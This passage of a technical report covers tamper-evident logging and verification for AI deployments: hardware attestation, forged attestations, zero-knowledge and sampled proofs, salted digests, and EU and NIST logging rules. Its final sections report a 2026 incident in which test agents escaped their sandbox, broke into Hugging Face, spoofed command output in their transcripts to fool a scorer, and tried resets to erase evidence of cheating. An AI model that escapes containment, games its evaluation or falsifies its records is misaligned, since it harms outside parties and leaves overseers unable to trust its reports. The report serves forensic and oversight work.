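The user's device does the checking, so a server running an unlisted release would receive nothing it could decrypt. The example company could do the same by having its customers' applications refuse to send requests to any server that lacks a valid statement.

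Apple calls the log "tamper-proof", but describes a tamper-evident one, from which nobody can remove a release without detection. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac verify the log's consistency, download each release and run it in a virtual machine. Apple has also published the source code of the programs that create and check the attestations, and offers up to $100,000 to anyone who finds a way to run unattested code.

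Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of its appearance in the log, or sooner if an update replaces it. Until then, devices may trust a release that no outsider has inspected. If Apple put a harmful release in the log, researchers might discover it only after users had sent it their data, but Apple could not then deny having listed it.

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute (PCC) for privacy, so it has no general-purpose logging and its servers delete each request after answering it. The public log lists software releases, so it can help an investigator establish which software could have answered a request, but not what anyone asked. An operator could use the same mechanism to prove that its servers were running software that logs every request.

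### Comparable services and GPU attestation in 2026

In June 2026, Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centres (Apple, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*). The servers there combine Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla of Google write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026) that the two companies also developed open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect it. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer. InfoQ (2026) reported that Apple was keeping its own servers running alongside the new ones.

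GPUs need their own attestation because they hold a language model's weights and do most of its computation. NVIDIA supplies PCC with Blackwell GPUs that support confidential computing. InfoQ also reports that Google now rents out protected virtual machines with a cheaper Blackwell GPU, in preview, and that DigiCert checks attestations independently of Google.

Google's comparable service, Private AI Compute, runs Gemini models on Google's AI chips. For the first release, Google had an external auditor review the design and left deeper independent verification for later. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) distinguishes review by the company itself, by a third party and by the wider community. PCC's public images allow community review, while users of Google's first release had to rely on the auditor.

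### What a valid statement leaves open

Attestation establishes what software the server loaded, but not whether that software is free of flaws. If the approved version of the support assistant has a bug that drops one log entry in a thousand, every attestation statement about it will still be valid, even if an engineer planted the bug and the reviewers missed it. An attacker may also exploit a flaw in approved software after it has started, without changing the digests recorded at start-up.

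A start-up digest can't by itself cover the values of settings that can alter a server's behaviour between restarts, so the software has to restrict the permitted values or measure each change. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' published terms, reproduces a contents list of Apple's PCC security guide that mentions such settings.

Attestation does not verify the inputs either. If an intruder on the gateway rewrites a customer's question before it reaches the server, the attested software will log and sign the altered question. The company could also run a second, unattested server and send some requests there. The attested log would then be genuine but incomplete, so it matters that customers' devices refuse unattested servers.

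ANSSI warns that cloud providers commonly insert their own start-up firmware into the protected virtual machines they rent out, and that the attestation statement may not cover every layer. It also argues that customers can never meaningfully attest cloud services, such as databases, that providers advertise as "confidential" but operate themselves.

### Forged attestations

Hardware attestation depends on the processor's signing key staying secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, which showed that people with physical access to a server could forge attestations from recent Intel processors. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the team produced a statement with nonsensical digests that passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. The team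 also extracted private signing keys from a widely used encryption program on an AMD machine, according to The Hacker News (2025), so a log-signing key in protected memory could be at similar risk. The researchers told SecurityWeek that the work also affects NVIDIA GPUs, because their attestation relies on a protected virtual machine on the main processor.

The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used the method in a real attack, and noted that software countermeasures would probably be expensive. Neither chip maker offered a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the company's position that its protection doesn't cover such physical attacks, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no mitigation. The forum post adds that Intel can't fix the weakness by updating the code inside its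 processors.

The vendors' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud provider and mainly fears remote intruders. It helps much less when the operator is the suspect, because the operator may own the building that houses the servers. The example company keeps its servers on its own premises, so its managers could have given someone access to the hardware. An attestation from one of these servers is useful evidence that no outside intruder tampered with the machine remotely, but it is weak evidence in a dispute between the company and a customer.

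ANSSI is even more pessimistic, concluding that confidential computing can't protect data against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. It advises users who distrust a provider to choose another one or buy their own hardware. That advice suits an organisation protecting its own data. But a customer who wants proof of what an AI company did would be better off if the company's servers were in someone else's data centre, because the company would then need the data centre's operator to help it forge an attestation.

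Apple's design includes several partial defences. Apple photographs the components of its own servers at high resolution before sealing each machine with a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when the machines arrive at the data centre. Apple also routes requests so that an attacker who compromises one server can't steer a chosen person's requests to it. For the servers at Google, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware and requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak users' data. A verifier who accepts only machines listed in the ledger can reject a statement signed with a key from any other processor, even a genuine one. The ledger helps less if the attacker has access to a listed machine.

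### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof can be trusted regardless of who has physical access to the server. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short value that ties it to those weights without revealing them. With each answer, the provider supplies a proof that the answer was computed from the prompt and the committed weights. A proof that also hides the weights from the person checking it is called a zero-knowledge proof.

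Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, applies this to language models one layer at a time. The commitment to the weights is the root of a Merkle tree. If hₖ stands for the numbers that come out of layer k, and Wₖ for that layer's weights, an honest server computes:

hₖ = f(hₖ₋₁, Wₖ)

The server makes a commitment Bₖ to each layer's output and a proof that this equation holds for the committed weights. It also links the commitments in a hash chain:

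cₖ = hash(cₖ₋₁, Bₖ, k)

The checker verifies every proof and confirms that the output commitment of each layer matches the input commitment of the next. To pass, a provider that used a cheaper model would need either a false proof for some layer or two different sets of numbers with the same commitment. Wang puts the chance of success below 10⁻³⁶ under standard cryptographic assumptions, although a large quantum computer would break one of those assumptions.

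Language models also use functions, such as exponentials, that these proof systems handle badly. NanoZK looks up the functions' values in tables of 65,536 entries. In tests on three models, using the tables changed a standard measure of prediction quality by less than 0.01%.

Generating these proofs is slow. On one processor without a GPU, Wang measured 6.3 seconds to prove the simpler half of a layer, not counting setup. The other half, the attention mechanism, took 0.9 seconds in a toy version with 16 numbers per token and 184 seconds with 256. The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, has 124 million weights and uses 768 numbers per token. Wang could prove complete layers only up to 128 numbers per token, because the next size needed more than 64 GB of memory. Each layer of that size took 94 seconds.

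Wang projects that proving all 12 layers of GPT-2 would take about 14 minutes on one GPU, or two minutes on twelve. The proofs would total only 83 KB, but checking them one after another would take about six minutes. Anyone who had the weights could rerun GPT-2 in far less time, so such a proof is mainly useful when the provider won't show the auditor the weights.

Complete proofs have also been produced for larger models. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that zkLLM, an older system, needed 803 seconds of GPU time to prove one run of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. At that speed, proving every answer from the support assistant would require about 40,000 GPUs running continuously. Proving a random 432 of its 4.32 million daily answers would require about four. If a different model had written 1% of the day's answers, the sample would have a nearly 99% chance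 of including at least one of them, and the company would be unable to produce a valid proof for that answer.

Even a complete proof depends on information in the log. Wang's proof ends with the model's scores for the next token. To show that the logged words followed from those scores, the company also has to record the seed, as it would for a replay.

### Checking only part of the computation

TensorCommitments is much faster because it checks only a sample of the calculation. The server commits to the intermediate numbers of the whole run before it learns which ones the auditor will ask for. The auditor then picks some layers, requests individual values and recalculates them from the model's weights.

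The commitment treats the numbers as points on a polynomial. Suppose a layer produced 2, 5 and 10 at positions 1, 2 and 3. These fit f(X) = X² + 1. If the auditor asks for position 3, the server answers 10 and supplies X + 3 as proof, because:

f(X) − 10 = X² − 9 = (X − 3)(X + 3)

A server that answered 11 couldn't complete the proof, because X² − 10 can't be divided by X − 3 without a remainder. To keep the proof short, the auditor checks the equation at only one secret point, which is hidden in the system's public parameters. If that point were 7, the left side would be 50 − 10 = 40 and the right side would be 4 × 10 = 40.

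The point must stay secret. Someone who knew it was 7 could make the false answer 11 pass the check by supplying a proof whose value there is 9.75, since 4 × 9.75 = 39 = 50 − 11. Whoever sets up the system therefore has to destroy the secret, or several parties have to create it jointly so that none of them knows it. The real system uses polynomials in several variables, which speeds up the server's work.

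On Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, the server needed 98.6 milliseconds to create the evidence after a run of about ten seconds. Checking the evidence took 12 milliseconds without a GPU, and the server sent 880 bytes. The method detected 96.02% of the researchers' attacks, which included altered weights and prompts. It detected 95% to 96% of attacks on three newer models with 9 to 14 billion weights.

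The attacks it misses are a consequence of sampling. If the auditor selects an altered layer with probability p, a fraction r of that layer's values is wrong, and the auditor tests n of them, the chance of missing the alteration is at most about:

1 − p × [1 − (1 − r)ⁿ]

With p = 0.5, r = 0.1 and n = 20, a single audit has a 56% chance of missing a lasting change. The chance that ten independent audits all miss it is about 0.3%, but someone who altered only one answer would have a good chance of escaping detection.

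Baser and colleagues also tested a provider that knows how the auditor selects layers. When the auditor always chose the most influential layers, the provider could change the other layers without ever being caught, but only 3.98% of attacks both escaped detection and altered the answer. When the auditor chose layers at random, 19.82% of attacks escaped detection, and 10.62% both escaped and altered the answer. Mixing the two strategies gives every layer some chance of being audited. Changes smaller than the permitted rounding error always pass the audit.

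### Cost and trust compared

| Method | Scale reached | Cost | What the checker has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attestation | Commercial services such as PCC | Special hardware; one statement can cover many answers | The chip maker, the physical security of the server and the reviewers of the software |
| NanoZK | Small test layers; GPT-2 only as a projection | About two minutes per run on 12 GPUs (projected); 83 KB | The cryptography and the published commitment to the weights |
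| TensorCommitments | Models with 9 to 14 billion weights | 33 to 101 milliseconds per run; 880 bytes for Llama 2 | The secret setup and an unpredictable choice of samples |

For an operator like the example company, attestation is the only one of these methods that can cover the filters, logging code and serving software as well as the model. The two proof systems cover only the model's arithmetic, but they could be useful in a dispute over a few answers, where the customer doesn't trust the company's hardware and a wait of several minutes is acceptable.

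The proofs can't reveal an invented prompt or a deleted entry, and neither can replaying requests. An investigator still needs the customer's receipt or the gateway's list to find out whether a request took place.

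## Privacy, retention and legal duties

Many of the checks described so far work better when a company keeps more records for longer. Replaying a request requires its full text, and a Merkle log shows when any entry has been removed. But privacy law and some customers require the company to delete text or never store it.

### Reasons to delete text or not to record it

A log that a company keeps to investigate break-ins can also attract them, because it contains sensitive information. People tell a support assistant their names, addresses and order numbers, and sometimes why they missed a payment. Staff paste contracts, source code and passwords into an internal assistant. At about 600 tokens per request and four characters per token, the example company's log would grow by about 10 GB of text a day. Six months of that comes to a little under 2 TB, which fits on a portable drive.

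Some business customers buy zero-retention service, in which the provider agrees not to store prompts and answers after it has replied. The contract usually covers only the text, since the provider still needs token counts for billing. If a thief misuses the account, an investigator will find no prompts, just as if someone had switched off the invocation log. An intruder who can switch an account to zero retention can create this gap on purpose, so the company should set an alert for changes to that setting too.

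Customers can't see for themselves whether the provider deletes the text. Attestation can help if outsiders can inspect the attested software and confirm that it stores nothing, as they can with Apple's Private Cloud Compute.

### Salted digests

A company can put only a digest of the text in the permanent log and keep the text itself in a separate store, where it can be deleted. Ojewale and colleagues propose a similar design, with log entries containing digests and redacted summaries that point to fuller logs with stricter access controls.

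Although a hash function can't be reversed, a thief can easily recover a short prompt from its plain digest by hashing guesses until one matches. If a customer writes "Where is order 48213?", a thief who knows the usual wording has to try only the 100,000 possible five-digit numbers, which takes a laptop less than a second. A ten-digit phone number in a known sentence has 10 billion possibilities, which a single GPU computing a billion digests a second can try in ten seconds. Identical prompts also have identical digests, so the thief can see which customers asked the same thing without guessing.

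A salt prevents this. It is a random number that the software creates for each entry and hashes together with the text:

d = hash(salt, text)

With a 128-bit salt, the thief would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ salts for each guess at the text. The salt must stay out of the log, because a thief who had it could still test all 100,000 order numbers. Password databases usually store salts beside the digests, which stops a thief from using one precomputed table against every user, but that protection would be too weak for a prompt log.

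The demonstration software by Ojewale and colleagues records digests of each request and answer, but their description does not mention a salt. A company that adopts the design should add one.

### One deletion request in a Merkle log

Suppose the log has four entries and r-81c4 is the third. A small formula can again replace a real hash function. It multiplies the left-hand number by 10, adds the right-hand number and takes the remainder after division by 97. The text of r-81c4 is 58 and its salt is 31.

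| Calculated value | Inputs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salted digest of the text | 31 and 58 | 77 |
| h3, the digest of the log entry | Version 7 and 77 | 50 |
| H(1-2) | h1 = 35 and h2 = 64 | 26 |
| H(3-4) | h3 = 50 and h4 = 12 | 27 |
| Root, which the company signs as a checkpoint | 26 and 27 | 93 |

On 10 April, the customer behind r-81c4 asks the company to erase the conversation.

1. The company deletes the text and the salt from its text store. The log entry still contains version 7 and the digest 77.
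2. An auditor asks for proof that r-81c4 is in the log. The company supplies the entry, h4 and H(1-2). The auditor calculates 50, then 27, then 93, which matches the checkpoint from before the deletion.
3. The company adds a new entry to record the erasure. If the branch with this entry has the digest 62, the new root is 22, the result for 93 and 62. For a consistency proof, the company supplies 93 and 62. The auditor sees that 93 is the old root and that the two numbers together give the new one.

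Both proofs verify because neither used the text. If the company had instead changed the digest in the log entry from 77 to 0, the root of the first four entries would have been 2 rather than 93.

After the erasure, the log can still be used to verify a copy of the conversation, but not to recover the conversation itself. If the assistant sent the salt to the customer with the answer, a customer who kept both can show that 31 and 58 give 77. An engineer might erase an embarrassing conversation and falsely claim that the customer requested the erasure. The new entry should therefore name the person who approved the erasure and refer to the customer's request, which another department should keep.

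The time, the token counts and the caller also remain in the log. If the caller is one person's account, these are personal data too. The company can log a random number instead of the account name, keep the list that links numbers to accounts elsewhere, and delete a customer's entry from that list on request. Someone may still recognise a person from an unusual pattern in the logged times.

### Destroying the key to an entry

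Deleting text is laborious if backups and outside record keepers hold copies, and impossible if the text is on a write-once disc. The company can instead encrypt each entry with a separate random key, compute the log's digests from the encrypted entries and store the keys elsewhere. Destroying an entry's key makes every copy of the entry unreadable. At 32 bytes each, a day's keys take up about 138 MB.

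The keys have to be independent of each other. Schneier and Kelsey's log also encrypts each entry with a one-time key, but the trusted machine can compute all of these keys from the first secret, A₀, so destroying the key for r-81c4 would achieve nothing while A₀ exists.

The company needs backups of the keys, because a disk failure could otherwise make the whole log unreadable. But a forgotten backup can undo an erasure by restoring the deleted key. If the company keeps each backup for 14 days, an erasure takes full effect only after that time. Even then, anyone who copied the key earlier, or who breaks the cipher years later, can read the entry.

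An intruder who gets into the key store could make months of entries unreadable in seconds by destroying their keys. The log's proofs would still verify, and the damage would look like many erasures with no matching customer requests. Requiring two people to approve each key's destruction, and then a few days' wait before it happens, would make this harder.

### Separating readers from writers

The serving software has to add entries to the log but doesn't need to read old ones. The company can have the software encrypt each entry's key with a public key, and give only the investigators the matching private key. An intruder on the server could then read new requests as they arrive, but not older log entries. The investigators should be able to read entries but not add or change them.

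Ojewale and colleagues want access to the logs to be auditable too. In their design, exporting entries for a review can create a new entry recording who inspected which evidence and when. For auditors outside the company, they suggest signed pointers that identify an entry and include a few harmless fields, such as the model version. The auditor can then check that the entry exists and is intact without reading a customer's prompt.

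### The EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act has logging rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An ordinary customer-support assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

The law's provision on record-keeping, the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires that these systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The events have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, the article also sets a minimum:

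- the start and end of each use
- the database that the system searched
- the input that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

Article 12 doesn't demand full prompts and makes no mention of tampering.

Two other articles of the Act require organisations to keep logs. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a law firm's copy of the text, covers providers, which put a system on the market. The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, which use one. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Neither article requires a way to detect changes to the logs, but a regulator might argue that the Act's separate cybersecurity requirements, in Article 15, mean logs need protection.

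The Act's three logging articles (12, 19 and 26) do not apply yet. They were due to cover most high-risk systems from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the amendments, which leave the wording of the three articles unchanged. However, the European Commission may limit Articles 12 and 19 for such products where other EU law gives equal protection.

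A high-risk system that is already in service on the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption for older systems gives some operators a new motive to falsify version metadata. A company that redesigned its system in 2028 might try to avoid the logging duties by making the new version look like the one from 2027.

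The European Union's AI Office, which supervises some AI operators directly, can also order them to retain the data and documents it needs to check compliance. An operator can be fined for answering the office's questions with incorrect or misleading information, which would seem to include a falsified log. The office has five years from an infringement to impose a penalty, so an operator that keeps its logs for only six months may have deleted the relevant ones before the office asks for them.

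### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have an organisation erase their personal data in certain cases, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for, or when the person withdraws the consent it relied on. The organisation normally has a month to respond. It may refuse if, for example, a law requires it to keep the data or it needs them for a legal claim.

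The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, while the GDPR's right to erasure doesn't apply where a legal obligation requires keeping the data. The 2026 amendments restate that data protection law applies to personal data processed under the AI Act, but they don't settle which rule prevails when a customer wants a three-month-old log entry erased. A company can avoid most such conflicts by keeping a record of events for six months and storing the text of conversations so that it can be erased separately.

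The GDPR doesn't define erasure, so regulators and courts have to decide whether destroying a key or a salt counts as erasure. It requires appropriate security for personal data, including protection of their integrity, but doesn't prescribe tamper-evident logs.

### NIST's controls

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, applies to the information systems of US federal agencies, and many companies use it voluntarily. Control AU-9, which Jing cites, calls for protecting audit information from changes and deletion, and for alerting designated staff when someone detects either. The basic control doesn't include cryptographic protection of the log's integrity, which is a separate enhancement.

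AU-10 requires irrefutable evidence that a person, or a program acting for that person, performed certain actions. Each organisation chooses which actions this covers, and they could include approving a model version. A digital signature can provide this evidence, unless someone deletes the whole record.

| Provision | Must logs exist? | Must the organisation keep them? | Must tampering be detectable? |
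| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Yes, the system must be able to record events | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Relies on Article 12 | Yes, providers for at least six months | No |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Relies on Article 12 | Yes, deployers for at least six months | No |
| GDPR, Article 17 | No | No, and it may require deletion | No |
| NIST AU-9 | No, it protects logs that exist | Sets no period, but forbids unauthorised deletion | Partly; it requires alerts, and cryptographic checks are an enhancement |
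| NIST AU-10 | Yes, evidence of chosen actions | Sets no period | For edits to that evidence, but not for missing records |

A company could therefore meet the AI Act's three logging articles with an ordinary file that any administrator can edit.

### Standards for AI logging

Technical standards may fill some of this gap. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one written for Article 12. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither was finished. The international text had reached its final draft, and the European one had reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment.

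*prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), an earlier draft of the international text from the European standards committee CEN, requires organisations to identify their needs for integrity and confidentiality. It lists checking the data for tampering among the things that logging "can include", which in a standard means that the check is optional. The draft also requires documentation of what the system does when its log memory is full. An investigator could use this to judge whether a full log explains missing entries.

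CEN's draft *prEN 18229-1* goes further on log retention. If a system could cause irreversible harm, its logs must last until people can identify the harm and trace its cause. The draft also interprets traceability under Article 12 to mean that the logs must hold enough information to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market, and a version name alone would be poor evidence of that.

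CEN lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the European standard, about six months before the first new deadline. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, following a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only after the Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. If that review takes more than six months, the first operators will have to comply without an approved standard.

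### How much to log

People who favour minimal records argue from the user's interests. The GDPR limits organisations to personal data that are "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose. On this view, possible use in a future investigation is not a good enough purpose, because it would justify keeping every conversation. Someone who asks a chatbot about a debt or an illness has done nothing to invite monitoring. Text that is never stored also can't leak, so users don't have to rely on every future administrator and owner of the company to protect it. Apple took this position with Private Cloud Compute.

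Ojewale and colleagues, who advocate thorough logging, accept part of this argument. They prefer logging metadata to logging raw text, and warn against using the existence of logs to justify surveillance of workers or users.

Fuller records are useful because harm can take a long time to surface. In the bank example from the same paper, the complaint about the unsuitable mortgage comes months after the release. If the bank had deleted the conversation and the customer had no copy, the customer would have trouble proving what the assistant advised. Early deletion is supposed to protect customers' privacy, but it can also protect a company from their complaints. It is also hard to choose the right minimum to record beforehand because, according to the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

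The privacy argument is strong for prompts and answers but much weaker for the control-plane log and the version metadata, which contain some staff names but normally no customers' conversations. The example company could keep those records for years. It could keep the text of conversations for 30 days, or longer where someone has complained, and salted digests and token counts for six months. A thief would then find about a sixth as many conversations as in a full six-month log, but the company could not read the prompts behind any misuse it discovered more than 30 days after it happened. For an assistant that helps doctors plan treatment, 30 days would be too short, because patients may not discover an error until much later.

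## What investigators can conclude from missing or altered records

Investigators seldom have a complete record of a deployment, because retention limits, redaction and lost entries leave gaps. They may conclude that nothing happened if a log shows nothing, or that somebody hid something if part of it is missing. Each conclusion depends on three premises, which investigators can check one at a time.

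### When the log shows nothing

Suppose someone accuses an engineer at the example company of sending a harmful request through the support assistant, and a search of the invocation log finds no such request. The search clears the engineer only if the software would have logged the request, the entry would have survived until the search, and the search would have found it. But the software may log only a sample of requests, the entry may have been deleted when its retention period expired, or the search may have missed a request with unusual wording.

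Let a, b and c be the probabilities that these premises hold, each assuming the ones before it. The chance that a real request leaves nothing for the investigators to find is:

1 − a × b × c

With illustrative values of 90%, 80% and 70%, this is 49.6%, so the search would miss a real request about half the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much an empty search should count. If the investigators gave the accusation a 10% chance beforehand, and the search never flags an innocent person, the chance afterwards is:

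(0.1 × 0.496) / (0.1 × 0.496 + 0.9 × 1) = 5.2%

A better search that raises c to 95% would lower this to 3.4%. Searching a protected copy of the log, which raises b to 99%, would lower it to 4.0%. Doing both would lower it to 1.7%.

### When part of the log is missing

Investigators can conclude that someone deleted log entries to hide an attack only if they know that the missing entries should have existed, that no ordinary fault removed them, and that whoever removed them was hiding the attack. Investigators can easily overlook the third condition once they have proof that the deletion was deliberate. Blackpanda's *Internal Staff Strips Vietnamese Business Process Outsourcing Firm’s Security Monitoring System* (2026) describes a company whose alert rules and operational data kept disappearing for weeks. The incident responders traced the deletions to current employees, who were hiding their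 search for other jobs.

The table applies Bayes' rule to 10,000 weeks of a log, using illustrative numbers. An intruder is present in 1% of weeks, and gaps appear in 60% of those weeks and 5% of the others.

| Weeks | With an intruder | Ordinary | Probability of an intruder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| With a gap | 60 | 495 | About 11% |
| With a clean log | 40 | 9,405 | About 0.4% |

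Finding a gap in a log makes an intruder about eleven times as likely as before, but almost 90% of gaps have an innocent cause. A log without gaps is only weak evidence that there was no intruder, because the log has no gap in 40% of the weeks with an intruder.

The result depends heavily on how reliable the log normally is. If the company fixed its software so that gaps appeared in only 0.5% of ordinary weeks, the same gap would mean a 55% chance of an intruder. The result also depends on how likely an intruder seemed before investigators checked the log. If they already had other reasons to put the chance at 30%, a gap should raise it to 84%. A clean log would lower it only to 15%, which is too high to close the case.

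Further evidence can raise or lower the probability that an intruder was present. Suppose an administrator logged in from an unfamiliar address just before the gap, and that such logins precede 30% of gaps in weeks with an intruder and 1% of gaps in other weeks. About 18 of the 60 gaps in weeks with an intruder and 5 of the 495 in other weeks would fit, so the probability rises to 78%. Suppose instead that a maintenance record explains the gap, as it does for 5% of gaps in weeks with an intruder and 80% of the others. Then 3 and 396 gaps fit, and the probability drops to 0.75%.

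These percentages have to come from weeks with a gap, because the gap and the unfamiliar login may share a cause. For example, a server crash can create a gap and also lead an engineer to log in from home late at night. Investigators who used the rate of unfamiliar logins in all weeks would treat two effects of the same crash as independent evidence of tampering.

### Hugging Face's reconstruction of an intrusion

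In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into the production servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported more than 17,000 recorded events. The company did not yet know which model was responsible or whether the intruder had reached customers' data. By 27 July it had recovered about 17,600 actions dating from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Fortune (2026) reported that most of them failed.

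Hugging Face's own logs were only part of the evidence. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the company explaining that it reconstructed the agent's actions from the agent's logs on an outside code sandbox that it had used as a base. Those logs covered the attacker's side of the intrusion, including steps that never reached Hugging Face.

Investigators understood many of the log entries only later. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several of Hugging Face's security systems raised alerts during the attack, but nobody connected them in time. The agents had also encoded their traffic, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys that investigators recovered after decoding it. In the formula above, a and b were high for those secrets, but c was 25%.

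OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal software repository, so they took it offline and preserved its storage. The incident response leaders did not realise that the agents were communicating with each other. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

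Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could identify the attacker from its own records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved from an outside storage account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. It had also seen the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

A third record came from an outside threat-intelligence team, which wrote in SC World that it had found two public repositories where the agents stored tools and stolen files. The team retrieved 510 of the 544 objects there. The retrieved objects cover eight and a half hours, or about 8% of the campaign. The team could partly reconstruct the operation command by command, but it could not determine the purpose of one change to a container image (a packaged program). Live credentials had also been publicly accessible,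 so a later login with one of them would not prove that an OpenAI agent was responsible.

The investigation's negative findings differ in strength. Hugging Face found that its published packages matched their expected digests, which is strong evidence that nobody had altered them. It also used records of network traffic to rule out bulk extraction from an internal database. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns against reading such a finding as proof that nothing left the network. OpenAI's report lists material that did leave, including four private code repositories.

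The two companies' accounts also seem to conflict. According to noze's summary, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches in its source code. OpenAI says an agent modified a private repository and opened a draft request to merge the change, and that somebody then closed the request and deleted the branch. Both accounts can be correct if the review covered only what remained, but someone who read only the first would probably conclude that the agents had changed nothing.

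### The transcripts OpenAI gave to outside investigators

OpenAI held the transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and gave about 1,300 of them to three researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the non-profit Redwood Research. The researchers also had 1.2 million entries from an improvised message board used by some 1,200 agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found during six days at OpenAI's offices.

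The transcripts changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face had inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. The reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time suggested that about 60 mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' work. The researchers did not check this classification closely, and the two motives often overlapped.

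The researchers measured how complete their records were. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Of the 15 messages related to the attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity. It then provided a larger set, in which the researchers traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action and attributed six more to a known agent. One message remained unexplained, so agents outside the set could still have written as many as about 5% of the messages.

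Without the message board, the researchers could not have run this test. The first 285 transcripts would have looked complete, and any claim that they showed no sign of something would have been based on less than a third of the activity.

Some of the remaining gaps arose because the test system sometimes reset an agent's environment to an earlier state, which erased the latest part of its transcript. The researchers estimate this removed 3% to 4% of the activity. However, some agents had tried to trigger resets to remove evidence of cheating, and a deliberate reset would have left the same gap as an accidental one. The agents discussed their attempts on the board and kept failing, so the researchers think none succeeded before 13 July.

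Altered entries were a more serious problem. In at least 96 transcripts, or over 7%, agents made the recorded output of a command differ from what the command would have produced. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST" instead. All the cases found were small, obvious tests. An earlier search for deception missed them, and a later search designed to find them still missed at least one known case, so 96 is a minimum.

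These agents tampered with records to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts, and apparently not to hide the attack on Hugging Face. They seldom reasoned about deceiving people. Many also edited or deleted log files in their own environments, but this didn't affect the transcripts because OpenAI recorded those separately.

The message board had weaker protection. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a week after agents had gained administrator access to the software that held it. The researchers saw only failed attempts to delete messages. They consider major changes unlikely but could not rule them out. A digest of the board taken each day and stored elsewhere would have limited the doubt to messages written since the last digest.

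Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so AI models did most of the reading. The main one was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had carried out about 5% of the agents' activity in the attack. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. They had no access to transcripts from after 13 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's systems, so it remains unknown whether any agent altered its transcript then. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact non-public information from the report.

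### Asymmetric Security's review of public data

In *Rogue Agents Investigation* (2026), Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues at the company Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours examining reports that OpenAI agents had targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September 2026. They used only public data, such as web archives and published reports from a website-scanning service.

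These sources showed that agents had looked for exposed configuration files and tried to manipulate a US government database, but not that either attempt succeeded. The agents got data from test versions of several websites, including that of Australia's health statistics agency, but as far as the team knows, all of it was already public.

The team could not rule out access to sensitive data because some of the agents' methods left records that it could not read or that no longer existed. An archived request proves only that somebody sent it. The affected websites' server logs might show whether sensitive data was accessed, since they usually list each request and the size of the reply. OpenAI's transcripts might also answer that question.

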